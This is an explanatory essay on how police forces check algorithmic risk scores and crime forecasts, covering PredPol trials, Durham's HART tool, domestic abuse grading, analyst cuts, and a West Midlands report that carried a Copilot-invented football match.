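A 95% agreement rate can arise in very different ways. Suppose three police forces each assess 1,000 people as either at risk or safe, and officers in each force change 50 of the scores:

| | Wrong scores at first | Wrong scores corrected | Right scores changed | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Force B | 300 | 50 | 0 | 250 |
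| Force C | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 |

All three forces would report that officers kept the score 95% of the time, but their officers differ in how well they review it. In force A, the system is good and the officers are excellent reviewers. In force B, the system is bad and officers miss most of its errors. In force C, officers would do better if they never changed the scores.

A low agreement rate is also hard to interpret, because it doesn't necessarily mean that officers checked the alerts carefully. The London officers rejected 38% of the alerts in 2018 and 2019, yet most of the people they stopped were the wrong ones.

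A force could tell these situations apart by asking officers in a sample of cases for their own assessment before showing them the score. If officers match the software 93% of the time without seeing the score, a final agreement rate of 95% is mostly real agreement. If they match it only 70% of the time, many are changing their assessments after seeing the score. To find out whether those changes are for the better, the force would also need to follow what happened to the people in cases where the officer and the software first disagreed.

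Outcomes are difficult to use in domestic violence cases because the protection that follows a raised score may prevent the attack. Reviewing old case files avoids part of this problem. Reviewers could look for danger signs that officers noted but did not act on, both in the 55 cases and in a similar number of low-scored cases where the woman was not attacked. They should not know which group a case belongs to, because anyone who knows that a man killed his partner will find warnings in his file.

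Facial recognition is easier to test. The force could mix pairs of similar-looking strangers among the real alerts and count how many the control room accepts. The control room should not send a description to officers on the street until the reviewer knows which pairs were tests. The test should also include some difficult pairs that do show the same person, because otherwise an officer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

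## When officers and a system disagree, who is more often right?

Researchers have sometimes given police staff and a statistical system the same task and counted the correct answers. This shows who is right more often, which agreement rates cannot. The system usually did better. Its lead was largest in one part of Los Angeles, where it scored more than twice as high as the analyst, and smallest against English custody officers, at less than two percentage points. Nearly all of these studies compare forecasts that the person and the system made separately, so they are weaker evidence on whether a person should overrule a forecast they have already seen.

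### Crime analysts against PredPol's algorithm

The most careful comparison is also the most contested. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, set the algorithm behind PredPol against working crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The algorithm estimates how many crimes to expect in a square per day:

expected crimes = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

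The first term, μ, is the square's long-term rate, and the second is the earthquake part. Each crime leads on average to θ more, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. In a hypothetical square, μ is 0.01, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds about 0.018 to the expected number of crimes, nearly tripling it. After a month, the same burglary adds only 0.001.

The analyst and the algorithm each marked 20 squares, each 150 by 150 metres, usually for a 12-hour shift. In Kent, nobody sent patrols to either set of squares. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, a random draw decided each day which map officers received, and the researchers scored each map on the days when officers had the other one. The table gives the share of crimes that fell inside the marked squares.

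| | Algorithm | Analyst | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

All three differences were statistically significant, although the counts were small. In Maidstone, for example, 60 crimes occurred in the squares the algorithm chose and 42 in those the analyst chose. Only about 14% of the squares on the two Maidstone maps were the same. Crimes in shared squares count for both, so the algorithm's lead came entirely from squares that only one of them chose.

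These percentages are not hit rates. The algorithm marked about 2,320 squares in Maidstone over 58 days, and at most one in 39 had a crime in it, compared with at most one in 55 of the analyst's.

The analysts lost despite their effort. The one in Kent spent three to four hours a day on the maps, mainly studying where known offenders and their associates lived and worked. The analysts in Los Angeles spent up to two hours and concentrated on clusters of recent crimes. The analysts did not do measurably better in any of the three areas than a simple map of the squares with the most crimes in the past seven days.

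The analysts' main mistake seems to have been moving their squares too often. In Southwest, 62% of the algorithm's squares were still on its map 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. The algorithm used a year of data and mostly stayed with places where crime had been high all year, while the analyst followed the latest crimes. It is therefore unclear how much the earthquake mathematics contributed. A plain count of the past year's crimes might have done nearly as well, but the trial tested only counts over three and seven days.

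If the system's advantage came mostly from drawing on a longer history, analysts could learn to do that too. *Clinical versus actuarial geographic profiling strategies*, by Bennell, Taylor and Snook, defends human predictions based on simple rules of thumb in a related task, estimating where an offender lives from the locations of the crimes.

The trial's format also suited the software. Analysts had to fill a quota of 20 squares, and between 8% and 19% of the squares they chose had no crime during the trial. Mohler and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to keep so many places in mind. A force with a human in the loop would normally ask analysts to correct the algorithm's map, but these analysts could not see it.

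### Do officers know where the crime is?

According to an old police saying, a good copper knows where the crime is happening. In *Chasing Ghosts?*, Ratcliffe and McCullagh tested this in 1998 by asking 65 officers in three parts of Nottinghamshire, England, to mark the local hot spots on a map. They then compared the marks with hot spots calculated from recorded crime.

Officers were most accurate for home burglary, placing 62% to 91% of their marks inside a real hot spot. They placed 41% to 60% correctly for vehicle crime and 37% to 46% for burglaries of shops, schools and other non-residential buildings. Even the lowest figure was about twice what random marks would have achieved, because the hot spots covered only a small part of each area.

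Officers seem to have known most about the crimes they cared about. At one station they were keen to tackle burglary but showed little interest in vehicle crime, which they described as "all over the ground", although the data showed 19 clusters of it. Some of the officers' apparent errors may reflect real changes in crime patterns, because the crime data ended four months before the period they were asked about.

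Macbeth (2015), in *Evidence-Based vs. Experience-Based Targeting of Crime and Harm Hotspots in Northern Ireland*, reached a much harsher conclusion about officers' judgement. In 2014, officers in the north-west of Northern Ireland marked 79 areas on a digital map for extra patrols. These areas contained 4,070 of the region's 19,217 stretches of street. Macbeth classed 263 stretches as hot because they had far more crime and antisocial behaviour than other affected stretches. The officers' areas included 99 of the hot stretches, so 97.6% of the stretches they had marked were not hot.

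That last figure was almost inevitable because the officers drew areas that were far too large. Even if the areas had included all 263 hot streets, about 94% of the marked streets would not have been hot. The officers' choices were still better than chance, since a random selection of the same number of streets would have included only about 56 hot ones. The odds of being hot were 2.3 times as high for a marked street as for an unmarked one. Macbeth misreads this ratio as meaning that officers chose wrong streets more than twice as often as right ones. In Londonderry, the largest town, however, the officers' areas were no better than chance.

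The study also cannot show that statistics would have forecast better, because the hot streets were identified from the same year's crime records. Macbeth acknowledges that she did not test which method predicts more future crime. In a later article, Macbeth and Ariel nevertheless conclude that preventive policing should rely on statistical forecasting instead of professional judgement.

For crime in general, the previous year's map would probably have been a good guide, because the number of incidents on a street in 2013 had a correlation of 0.84 with the number in 2014. But for home burglary, the correlation was almost zero among streets that had any over the three years, so the previous year's figures would have been little help in choosing between those streets. Of the officers' 79 areas, 12 were about home burglary.

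### Custody officers and HART

Durham Constabulary, in north-east England, had custody officers and software make forecasts about the same suspects. The software, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), predicted whether each suspect would commit a serious offence within two years (high risk), only less serious offences (moderate risk) or none (low risk). HART was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each sort a case through a series of questions and vote on the answer. It used 34 facts about each suspect, mostly about past offending, and learned from about 104,000 earlier custody events. The force used it to help decide who could join a programme that offered moderate-risk suspects an alternative to prosecution, according to *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018).

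The officers also recorded their own forecasts. Thompson (2022) reported in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* that, for people arrested between September 2016 and October 2017, HART was right 53.8% of the time and the officers 52.2%. Random guessing among three groups would be right only a third of the time, so the campaign group Fair Trials was too harsh in calling HART's result no better than flipping a coin. Rating everybody moderate would be a tougher comparison.

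The two results also show roughly who was right more often when officers and HART disagreed. Urwin (2016), in *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, found that officers and HART agreed in 56.2% of 888 cases from the first weeks of the pilot. When they agreed, they were right or wrong together, so HART's lead of 1.6 points must come from the cases where they disagreed. Out of every 100 suspects, they disagreed about 44, and HART was right about one or two more of those than the officers were.

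HART can therefore have been right in at most about 52% of the disagreements, and the officers in at most 48%. Both figures may have been much lower, because with three groups both sides can be wrong. This assumes that the agreement rate stayed the same throughout the pilot. If it did, always following HART would have been barely better than always following the officer.

HART and the officers disagreed most about the high-risk group. HART placed 15% of suspects there and officers 6%, and officers agreed with only about one in ten of HART's high-risk ratings. The gap was partly deliberate. Urwin, who was Durham's head of criminal justice, explained in the University of Cambridge's *Helping police make custody decisions using artificial intelligence* that the worst error would be to rate someone low who then committed a serious crime. The designers set up HART to avoid that error, even if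 that meant rating more people too high. Overall accuracy counts both errors equally, so it understates the value of a tool designed to accept more of one to avoid the other.

Thompson also reports that HART had given a high rating to 89.8% of the people who returned to custody for a serious offence, and officers had given one to 81.2%. These figures are hard to believe. If they were true, both HART and the officers would have given a high rating to at least 71% of those people. But in Urwin's sample, both gave a high rating to only 1.6% of all suspects, so hardly more than 2% of suspects could have gone on to commit a serious offence. HART had also identified only 53% of such people in an earlier test. The percentages probably measure something else.

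HART's accuracy fell from 68.5% when its designers built it to 62.8% on nearly 15,000 custody events from 2013, and then to 53.8% in the pilot. Urwin notes that a similar model for American probationers lost 8.3 points when researchers tested it on new data. Durham stopped using HART in September 2020 because of the resources needed to keep it up to date and oversee it properly.

### Grading domestic abuse

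Software more clearly outperforms officers in assessing domestic abuse, mainly because the officers' grades are so weak. In most British forces, officers ask the victim 27 questions from a form called DASH, then use professional judgement to grade the risk as standard, medium or high. Inspectors found in 2014 that ten of 28 forces graded fewer than 10% of their cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80% that way. Abuse can hardly vary that much across the country.

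Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, checked the grades against what happened in Greater Manchester. They counted a case as violent if the same couple came back to police attention within a year for an injury or a sexual offence. Their percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 calls:

| | Violence followed | No violence followed |
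|---|---|---|
| Graded high | 13 | 72 |
| Graded medium or standard | 105 | 810 |

Officers missed 105 of the 118 violent cases. Their grades were wrong 177 times in all, while never predicting violence would have been wrong only 118 times. That is a poor reason to give up on grading, because never predicting violence would protect nobody. A more serious problem is that high grades were very little help in identifying violent cases, since violence followed 16% of them and 11.5% of the other grades.

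A machine-learning model given the same questionnaire answers did better, if missing an attack counts as worse than a false alarm. A model that used the couple's criminal records from the past two years did better still, and adding the victim's questionnaire answers to it made little difference.

This is surprising, since the victim usually knows far more about the abuser than the police records do. *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) helps to explain it. The study covered about 61,000 incidents in a large British force and found officers' grades "little better than random". A statistical model that used the same answers was only modestly better, which suggests that the answers themselves were poor. In 19% of otherwise usable cases, the form said "not known" for every question. Turner and colleagues blame the difficulty of these conversations between police and victims. If a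 frightened victim answers few of the questions, both officers and models have little information to use.

A follow-up, *Predicting Domestic Abuse (Fairly) and Police Risk Assessment* (Turner, Brown and Medina-Ariza, 2022), found that its model was more accurate than the officers' grades for every ethnic and socioeconomic group examined, although it worked better for some groups than for others. The force in the 2019 study is anonymous and could be Greater Manchester, so these results may not be independent of those of Grogger and colleagues.

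Another advantage of criminal records is that the police have them before officers arrive. The Manchester researchers suggest scoring a call while the victim is still on the phone, then using a second, more sensitive check to weed out false alarms, according to LSE's *Artificial intelligence could help protect victims of domestic violence*.

### The broken leg

Even people who trust statistics accept that a person should sometimes overrule them. The psychologist Paul Meehl, who argued in 1954 that formulas generally predict behaviour better than experts do, gave the standard example. A formula puts the chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the formula's prediction, because it leaves out the broken leg, which matters more than everything the formula includes.

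Custody officers in Durham could easily come across such facts. HART used only Durham's own records, so a man with many violent convictions elsewhere in England could look like a first-time offender. An officer who checked the national database would see the convictions and have an excellent reason to raise his rating. Oswald and colleagues, who include HART's designers, concede that officers will "frequently" know of information that overrides the model's predictions, but nobody had measured how often this happened.

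A real broken leg has to be a fact that is missing from the model, reliable, and strong enough to change the answer. The danger is that officers will see broken legs too often. A suspect's rudeness at the custody desk is new information, but it is probably a weak guide to how they will behave over the next two years. An officer may also raise the rating of someone with 30 earlier offences because 30 seems a lot, but HART has already counted those offences, so the officer would be counting them twice.

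### Which overrides improve decisions?

To find out whether overrides help, a force should check whether officers were right more often than the system would have been in the cases where they overrode it. Their accuracy in other cases does not matter, because the system's answer stands in those cases.

Suppose a system predicts whether each of 1,000 people will reoffend, and 700 of its predictions are correct. Officers override 100 of the predictions. Because there are only two possible answers, either the officer or the system is right in each of these cases. If the officers are right in 60 of them, the number of correct predictions rises from 700 to 720 (700 − 40 + 60). If they are right in only 40, it falls to 680.

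People who are worse forecasters than the system can still improve it. Suppose that officers working alone would be right about only 600 of the 1,000. They disagree with the system about 300 people, and are right about 100 of them. If they override all 300 predictions, 600 of the final decisions are correct, the same as if they had worked alone. If they override only the 50 predictions for which they have a definite fact that the system lacks, and are right about 40 of those, the total rises to 730, which is better than either the officers or the system alone. The comparisons in Los Angeles, Kent and Durham therefore cannot settle whether overrides are a good idea, because that also depends on whether officers know when to override.

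The test needs adjusting when one kind of error is worse than the other. If missing an attack is ten times as bad as protecting someone needlessly, raising a low score is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. Officers could then be wrong in most of these overrides and still do more good than harm. This is one argument for the Spanish rule that officers may raise a VioGén score but not lower it. But in Greater Manchester, violence followed 11.8% of all calls, so by the same standard the average case would deserve the protection that goes with a high grade. A force with limited staff would still have to decide who needs it most.

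Forces need a fair number of overrides before they can conclude who is more often right. If officers are right in 60 of 100 overrides, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%, so they might be right only about half the time. Forces also need data on outcomes, which the study of US immigration officers' dissent did not include.

### Why the evidence is weaker than it looks

Patrols can make a good forecast look bad by preventing the crimes it predicted. In Southwest Los Angeles, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes when officers had the analyst's map and 3.9% when they patrolled the algorithm's squares. The patrols may have caused this difference, although it amounts to only a handful of crimes. The tests without patrols avoid this problem, so they are the most trustworthy part of the study.

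Nobody can run a test like that on domestic abuse, because it would mean leaving people in danger. As with VioGén, the extra help that follows a high grade can make a correct prediction look like a false alarm. But this probably does not explain why the grades in Greater Manchester predicted violence so poorly. Even if the help had prevented half of the violence in high-grade cases, officers would still have given lower grades to about four-fifths of the cases that would have turned violent without it.

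Another difficulty is that all of these studies score predictions against recorded crime, which depends partly on where officers patrol and who calls them. Macbeth warns that people in Northern Ireland who do not accept the legitimacy of the police may not report crime to them. An officer who sent patrols to an estate where people were afraid or unwilling to call would appear wrong. A statistical system has an advantage in this kind of test because it learns from the same kind of incomplete records that are used to score it.

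Some outcomes never become visible. In the HART study, a person who committed a burglary and got away with it counted as having stayed out of trouble. A person who spent most of the two years in prison might have been counted the same way. An officer who correctly judged either to be dangerous would get no credit.

Several of the researchers also had a stake in the result. Of the seven people who wrote up the Los Angeles and Kent trials, five held stock in PredPol, including two of its co-founders, and the other two worked for the police forces involved. Geoffrey Barnes, who helped to develop HART, also ran the comparison with custody officers and supervised Urwin's thesis. These ties do not make the numbers wrong. Barnes reported a very small advantage for his own tool, and the Los Angeles trial used random assignment and kept officers from knowing whose map they had. But when a company's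 founders choose the task, the opponents and the scoring, there is good reason to want someone else to repeat the test.

### Better forecasts and less crime

Forces buy these systems to reduce crime, but the case for the algorithm is much weaker there. The most quoted result from Los Angeles is a 7.4% fall in crime. CrimeSolutions describes this as a comparison with patrols based on the analysts' predictions, but Mohler and colleagues calculated it against an estimate of crime with no directed patrols.

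Patrolling the algorithm's squares for 1,000 minutes was estimated to prevent about one crime, compared with about half a crime in the analysts' squares. Only the first figure was statistically significant. The difference between them, about 0.5 crimes with a standard error of about 0.7, was not significant and could easily be chance. In the Foothill division, where each map guided patrols for 62 days, the counts used to score the two maps were 346 crimes on the algorithm's days and 347 on the analyst's.

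Even the estimate for the algorithm's squares is doubtful. The researchers randomised which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the squares, which depended on when they had time. On a day with many burglaries they would have had less time, so crime would be higher on days with less patrolling even if the patrols prevented nothing.

The research organisation RAND ran a randomised trial of a different prediction model in Shreveport, Louisiana. According to the R Street Institute, the trial found no meaningful drop in property crime.

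A better map may change little. In the invented city of 10,000 squares, suppose an analyst's map covers 8 of the evening's 20 burglaries and the software's map covers 10. If patrols prevent one in ten of the burglaries in the squares they watch, switching to the software prevents one extra burglary every five evenings. Keeping the analyst's map but making the patrols' response twice as effective would prevent four extra burglaries in the same period. Macbeth and Ariel have little faith in officers' ability to pick the right streets, and think officers' judgement is better suited to choosing what to do there.

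## What happens to the check when analyst posts are cut or the analyst's work is handed to AI?

Budget cuts give police forces a reason to buy software that sets priorities, and they remove staff who could check what it produces. In 2020 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, studied police use of data analytics in England and Wales for a government advisory body. According to ITPro's *"Crucial" oversight needed for police AI use*, RUSI concluded that these tools were spreading partly because of cuts, and that officers were struggling with "information overload". RUSI also wanted national guidance on how people and software work together, and continuous tracking of discrimination risk. Both would take staff time, which the cuts had made scarce.

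Prediction software appealed to forces short of money from the start. *Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) quotes the promise of "more with less" from a 2009 police magazine article about what the police could learn from Wal-Mart and Amazon about fighting crime in a recession. In one project that Veale and colleagues studied, automatic maps saved analysts several days of work. A force can use that time to check the maps more carefully, or it can cut analyst posts.

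### Scores for a force with too much to do

Marciniak interviewed seven members of a mid-sized English police force in 2018. Under pressure from budget cuts, the force had dissolved its priority crime teams, each focused on particular types of crime, and had begun to prioritise by person instead. Since 2016 its software had ranked every suspect and convicted offender in its database.

The score multiplies the person's risk of reoffending by a harm score. A decision tree estimates the risk from how recently, how often and at what intervals the person offended over the past two years. The harm score adds up fixed points for every offence in the person's career, for example 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary.

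In an invented case, a man with three burglaries on his record has a harm score of 120. Multiplying that by his estimated risk of reoffending, 0.5, gives a total of 60. If someone mistakenly adds a murder to his record, his harm score rises to 220 and, with the same estimated risk, his total rises to 110.

A chief inspector described a real error of this kind. A woman appeared on the force's most-wanted list because police had once arrested her, along with more than 20 other people, in a murder inquiry. They never charged her. The developers had meant to count only offences that led to a conviction or were still before the courts, so the arrest should not have raised her score. Officers did not recognise her name, so they read the records behind the score and took her off the list.

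Such errors are easy to make. One offender manager, an officer who supervises known offenders, pointed out that a single tick box determined whether someone was recorded as a suspect or a witness. In a paper file the mistake would probably have done little harm, but now it could push a person up the ranking. Every officer therefore had the new task of correcting the database, although the force had bought the software to save work.

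The software also flagged risks that officers had missed. After a neighbour reported a threat between two brothers, the officers who attended did not think it especially serious, but the software gave the case a very high score. Someone checked why and found that the young man who had made the threat had a history that made a stabbing plausible, so the force put much stronger protection in place. In another case, a woman received threats by post that quickly escalated until someone stabbed her. The software was little help because there was no earlier history from which to calculate a high score. Officers kept track of cases like hers themselves, which takes experience as well as time.

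The interviewees had plenty of freedom to question a score but much less to act on it. The chief inspector said that each person on his list needed three to six months of work, but that new names would appear at the next meeting two weeks later. The force had a detailed formula for ranking people but no policy on whom to drop or how far down the list to go. He went by "gut instinct" and tried to manage "maybe the top one or two".

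Staff shortages also made it riskier to leave a score unread. The chief inspector feared that after a serious crime someone would find a warning in the system and ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" Marciniak found that scores made decisions easier to defend as long as officers could show they had considered them, which an officer who had never had time to open the file would be unable to do.

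The force wanted to steer some offenders with high scores towards help with housing, addiction or mental illness, but the services that provide it had also lost funding. The police could still make arrests and seek court orders that ban a person from certain places or activities. Breaching such an order is punishable by up to five years in prison. A neighbourhood sergeant said colleagues handed out community protection warnings and notices "like confetti at times". Marciniak worries that forces will become very efficient at arresting the people with the highest scores while doing little to stop them offending again. Checking the scores would not prevent this, because it could happen even if every score were right.

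His study is encouraging about the check itself, since these officers read the files and corrected mistakes. But they were early adopters, and the manager promoting the software had suggested them. Marciniak did not sit in on their meetings or compare decisions before and after the cuts. The interviews show that keen, experienced officers can review scores sensibly when they have time, but a colleague who dislikes the software and has 50 other cases might not.

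### What half a team can check

An invented example shows why halving a team can remove far more than half of its checking. Four analysts each work 36 hours a week, or 144 hours in total. They spend 64 of those hours on meetings, weekly reports and requests from detectives, and the other 80 checking the 400 alerts the software generates each week. That gives them 12 minutes per alert, which is enough to read the latest crime reports, look up whether a suspect is in custody and sometimes ring a neighbourhood officer.

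The force then cuts two of the four posts. The remaining analysts have 72 hours between them, but the meetings, reports and requests still take 64. That leaves eight hours for checking, or 72 seconds per alert. Halving the staff has cut checking time by 90%. If the other work also fell by half, each alert would still get six minutes, so how much checking time is lost depends heavily on whether managers accept fewer reports.

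Suppose that 20 of the 400 alerts contain a mistake that a 12-minute check would reveal. The old team found all of them. The new team could spend its eight hours in several ways:

| Use of the eight hours | Alerts opened | Mistakes found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes each on 40 random alerts | 40 | 2 |
| 12 minutes each on the 40 highest scores | 40 | 8 |
| 72 seconds on every alert | 400 | 5 |

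The 2 in the top row is the average for a random tenth of the alerts. The other two results are assumptions. Checking the highest scores does best here because some mistakes, like the wrongly counted arrest, push a score up. A quick look finds only mistakes that are obvious on the screen.

The quick look would let three-quarters of the mistakes through. It would still seem the most thorough option, because the force could report that a human had reviewed 100% of its alerts and would not mention the mistakes it missed.

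The random sample finds the fewest mistakes, but only it lets the force estimate how many it is missing. One week of checks is too little for a reliable estimate. Two mistakes in 40 alerts suggest an error rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%. If the team finds 20 mistakes in 400 alerts over ten weeks, the interval narrows to about 3% to 8%. A sensible compromise would be to check perhaps 30 of the highest scores and 10 random alerts each week. None of these methods would find a dangerous person whose score was wrongly low, because there would be no alert to check.

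The team could also ask for fewer alerts, as some PRECOBS operators did by changing the software's settings. With 40 alerts a week, each would again get 12 minutes. But the other 360 would disappear without anyone deciding they were unimportant.

A program could look up whether the suspect in each of the 400 alerts is in custody, and could do so more reliably than a tired analyst. If that and similar look-ups cut a full check from 12 minutes to four, two analysts could check 120 alerts a week instead of 40. Staff would still have to find out anything that isn't in a database, such as the new locks that residents had told an officer about.

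### How a check wears away

A force rarely announces that it has stopped checking forecasts. After analyst posts are cut, staff might start by checking a sample, which is reasonable if they choose it at random and record what they find. In a busy week they might check only the forecasts that look odd. These will often be the ones that contradict what staff already believe, so they will miss mistakes that fit those beliefs.

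Others will keep opening every alert and approve almost all of them. In the invented example, an analyst who approves everything is right 95% of the time and always finishes by Friday. A manager who judges analysts only by how many alerts are waiting would think this one was the best on the team.

Eventually the output may go straight to patrols. If the only analyst on duty is ill, the shift manager has to choose between an unchecked map and no map. The unchecked map may well be the better choice for one evening. But if this happens every week, the force no longer has a system in which an analyst reliably checks the forecasts. This matters especially if it still tells the public that an analyst reviews each one.

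The trial in Los Angeles and Kent, where the algorithm outperformed the analysts, compared maps that each had produced separately. It did not test what happens when nobody corrects the algorithm's map, so it doesn't show that a force would lose little by cutting its analysts. A force might reasonably stop paying analysts to draw rival maps but keep them to remove squares from the algorithm's map after an arrest.

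The hardest loss to notice is the analyst's memory of known faults. One modeller told Veale and colleagues that their manager called them "the single point of failure for the entire force". Skilled staff in public bodies often leave for other agencies or companies. If someone else rebuilt the missing-persons model from the original records, for instance, the data would again include the mother's nightly phone calls, and the new modeller might not know to remove them.

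Models can also go wrong soon after officers start using them. The head of a forecasting project in a large city told Veale and colleagues that the probability of a correct prediction "just tanked" during the first four weeks of a trial, because patrols were changing where crime happened. The team decided to re-evaluate the model every two or three weeks and added data on where officers had gone and what they had done there. By the third update, the model was starting to handle these changes. Without a team to notice the problem, the software would have kept producing maps that looked as convincing as before.

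Poorer forces start in a weaker position because they tend to import software that richer ones developed. The person reading the map may then be "not quite qualified enough", as another modeller put it. A tax official worried similarly about a European country that was buying ready-made models from a large supplier but seemed unwilling to pay for staff who could understand or change them. Handover notes would help, and a list of known faults takes almost no effort to keep. But Veale and colleagues doubt that notes can pass on the critical skills that led someone to find the faults.

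When a force can no longer afford to maintain a system, withdrawing it may be the most responsible choice. Durham did this with HART in 2020.

### Job cuts in Los Angeles

It is hard to tell from a budget whether a police force has lost a check of this kind. In 2025, Los Angeles faced a deficit of nearly $1 billion. That July, the chief of police told a council committee that the city's budget for the year starting that month allowed for 248 potential layoffs among the police department's civilian staff (McDonnell, 2025). On 12 July, 222 of the 248 posts were still filled.

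The layoffs did not happen. In September the mayor announced agreements with the unions (Los Angeles Mayor's Office, *Mayor Bass Secures Agreements to Avert All Civil Service Layoffs*). Police officers would voluntarily take time off instead of pay for some of their overtime, and other city employees would accept up to five unpaid holidays. By 4 June 2026, only 45 police employees were still in posts the budget had eliminated, and Szabo (2026), the city's chief budget official, expected all of them to move to funded posts by July (*Status of Eliminated Filled Positions as of June 4, 2026*). None of the 45 was a crime analyst. Thirty were clerks and 12 were management analysts, which is a different job.

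The department's civilian workforce still shrank, from 2,646 employees at the start of the budget year to 2,450 the following April, and the department expected to have 2,396 by the end of June. These later figures come from McDonnell (2026), in *LAPD Comments on the Mayor's Proposed Budget for Fiscal Year 2026-27*. The expected fall of 250 nearly equals the number of layoffs the city had avoided.

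Cutting posts as people resign or retire is far better for staff than layoffs, but less clearly better for a check that depends on a few specialists. Managers who lay people off can at least decide which work to protect, whereas resignations and retirements leave gaps wherever those people happened to work. A unit could lose the one person who understood its software even though nobody chose to cut that job.

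The mayor's proposed budget for 2026–27 would also delete eight vacant civilian posts, two of them for crime and intelligence analysts. Nobody would lose a job, but the department would have fewer posts to fill later. McDonnell does not say in the letter how many such analysts the department employs, how long the two posts had been empty or what the analysts would have worked on. The department had also dropped PredPol six years earlier, so the deletions are not evidence that fewer people were checking predictions, let alone that officers made worse decisions.

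### The match that never took place

In the West Midlands, AI took over fact-finding, a different part of an analyst's work. Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. On 16 October the city's safety advisory group, which includes the council and the police, recommended that Maccabi's fans get no tickets. West Midlands Police had argued for this, largely because of the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier.

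The decision caused an outcry, and the group's chair asked the police to set out their evidence in writing for a fresh discussion on 24 October. The chief inspector of constabulary later examined that report. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists eight inaccuracies, including these:

| What the police report said | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
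| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Other people threw one Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

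A member of the force told inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". A hallucination is a false statement that a language model generates as though it were fact.

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament, attributes more of the errors to AI. Confidential evidence indicated that some of the main claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. According to the committee, a letter the police sent to the group's chair on 10 October already contained some of this material.

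The invented match cannot have caused the recommendation of 16 October, because it first appeared in the report for 24 October. The claims in the earlier letter could have contributed. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they briefed the group on 16 October, but he thought the commanders would have had them in mind. The ban might have gone ahead without Copilot, since the police also had real intelligence about the risk of disorder, including calls in some local communities for people to "arm themselves".

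### How the errors got through

Several people could have stopped the false match. The IOPC (2026), the watchdog that investigates police conduct in England and Wales, is examining an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A senior officer played a lead role in compiling the report, and others, including the chief constable, Craig Guildford, may have overseen it. The report then went to the advisory group. The committee understood why the group had not wanted to second-guess the police, but criticised it for failing to challenge evidence about events on the public record.

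A long chain of reviewers is reassuring only if each of them checks, which here would have meant spending a minute or two looking up one football fixture. Suppose four people each have a 50% chance of noticing a false statement. If they all check independently, it gets past them about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the first person checks and the other three assume that was enough, it gets through 50% of the time.

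The force had a dedicated intelligence structure to check information, but Cooke found that some of what was in the report had not passed through it. The commander responsible for intelligence on the operation had no part in preparing the report. As a result, the force had not properly validated everything it relied on.

Cooke does not blame staff cuts. He remarks on the unusually high number of police representatives at the advisory group's meetings, and on their seniority. Overload, the problem facing the analyst in the invented example, is therefore a poor explanation for this case. Too few of the many people paying attention to the match were asking where the claims came from.

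Cooke and the committee blame confirmation bias. The errors about Amsterdam support this explanation, because nearly all of them made the disorder, or Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse. Random errors should have gone in both directions. The pattern resembles selective adherence. An AI search can encourage this bias, since someone who asks about a club's violent fans is likely to get an answer about violence.

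People can also make such errors without AI. The figure of 5,000 officers may have come from a misunderstanding, since Dutch commanders say they had mentioned it when talking about an Israeli match in Paris. Guildford later called it a "professional assumption". The officer who spoke to the Dutch police had turned his handwritten notes into an email and thrown the notes away, so nobody could check them.

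The force then took months to establish that it had used AI. On 1 December Guildford told the Home Affairs Committee that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that the force did not use AI and that someone had found the match through a Google search. He corrected this in writing six days later. The committee accepted that he had not known about the use of AI, but found that others in the force had known before he spoke on 6 January. It criticised his "lack of professional curiosity".

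Evidence from the force also suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised. Banning a tool can make its output harder to check, because staff who use it anyway have a reason to hide it. A more useful rule would require a source for every claim in an intelligence report. A reader who saw "Dutch police, by video, 1 October" beside one statement and "Copilot, not verified" beside another would know which one to check first.

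Guildford has since left his post. On 26 August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating him, a senior officer and the staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It stressed that the investigation would not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. In September the inspectorate recommended that the government review its arrangements for public safety at events, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

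### PoliceAI and the time to check

While these inquiries were under way, the British government was setting up PoliceAI, a national centre to spread AI through the police. It formally opened on 10 June 2026 and grew out of an AI programme run by the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC). The College of Policing hosts the centre, which has about 50 staff and £75 million over three years, according to the NPCC's *New AI centre to free up frontline time*. An earlier figure of £115 million covered a wider range of police AI and automation projects, according to the UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet*.

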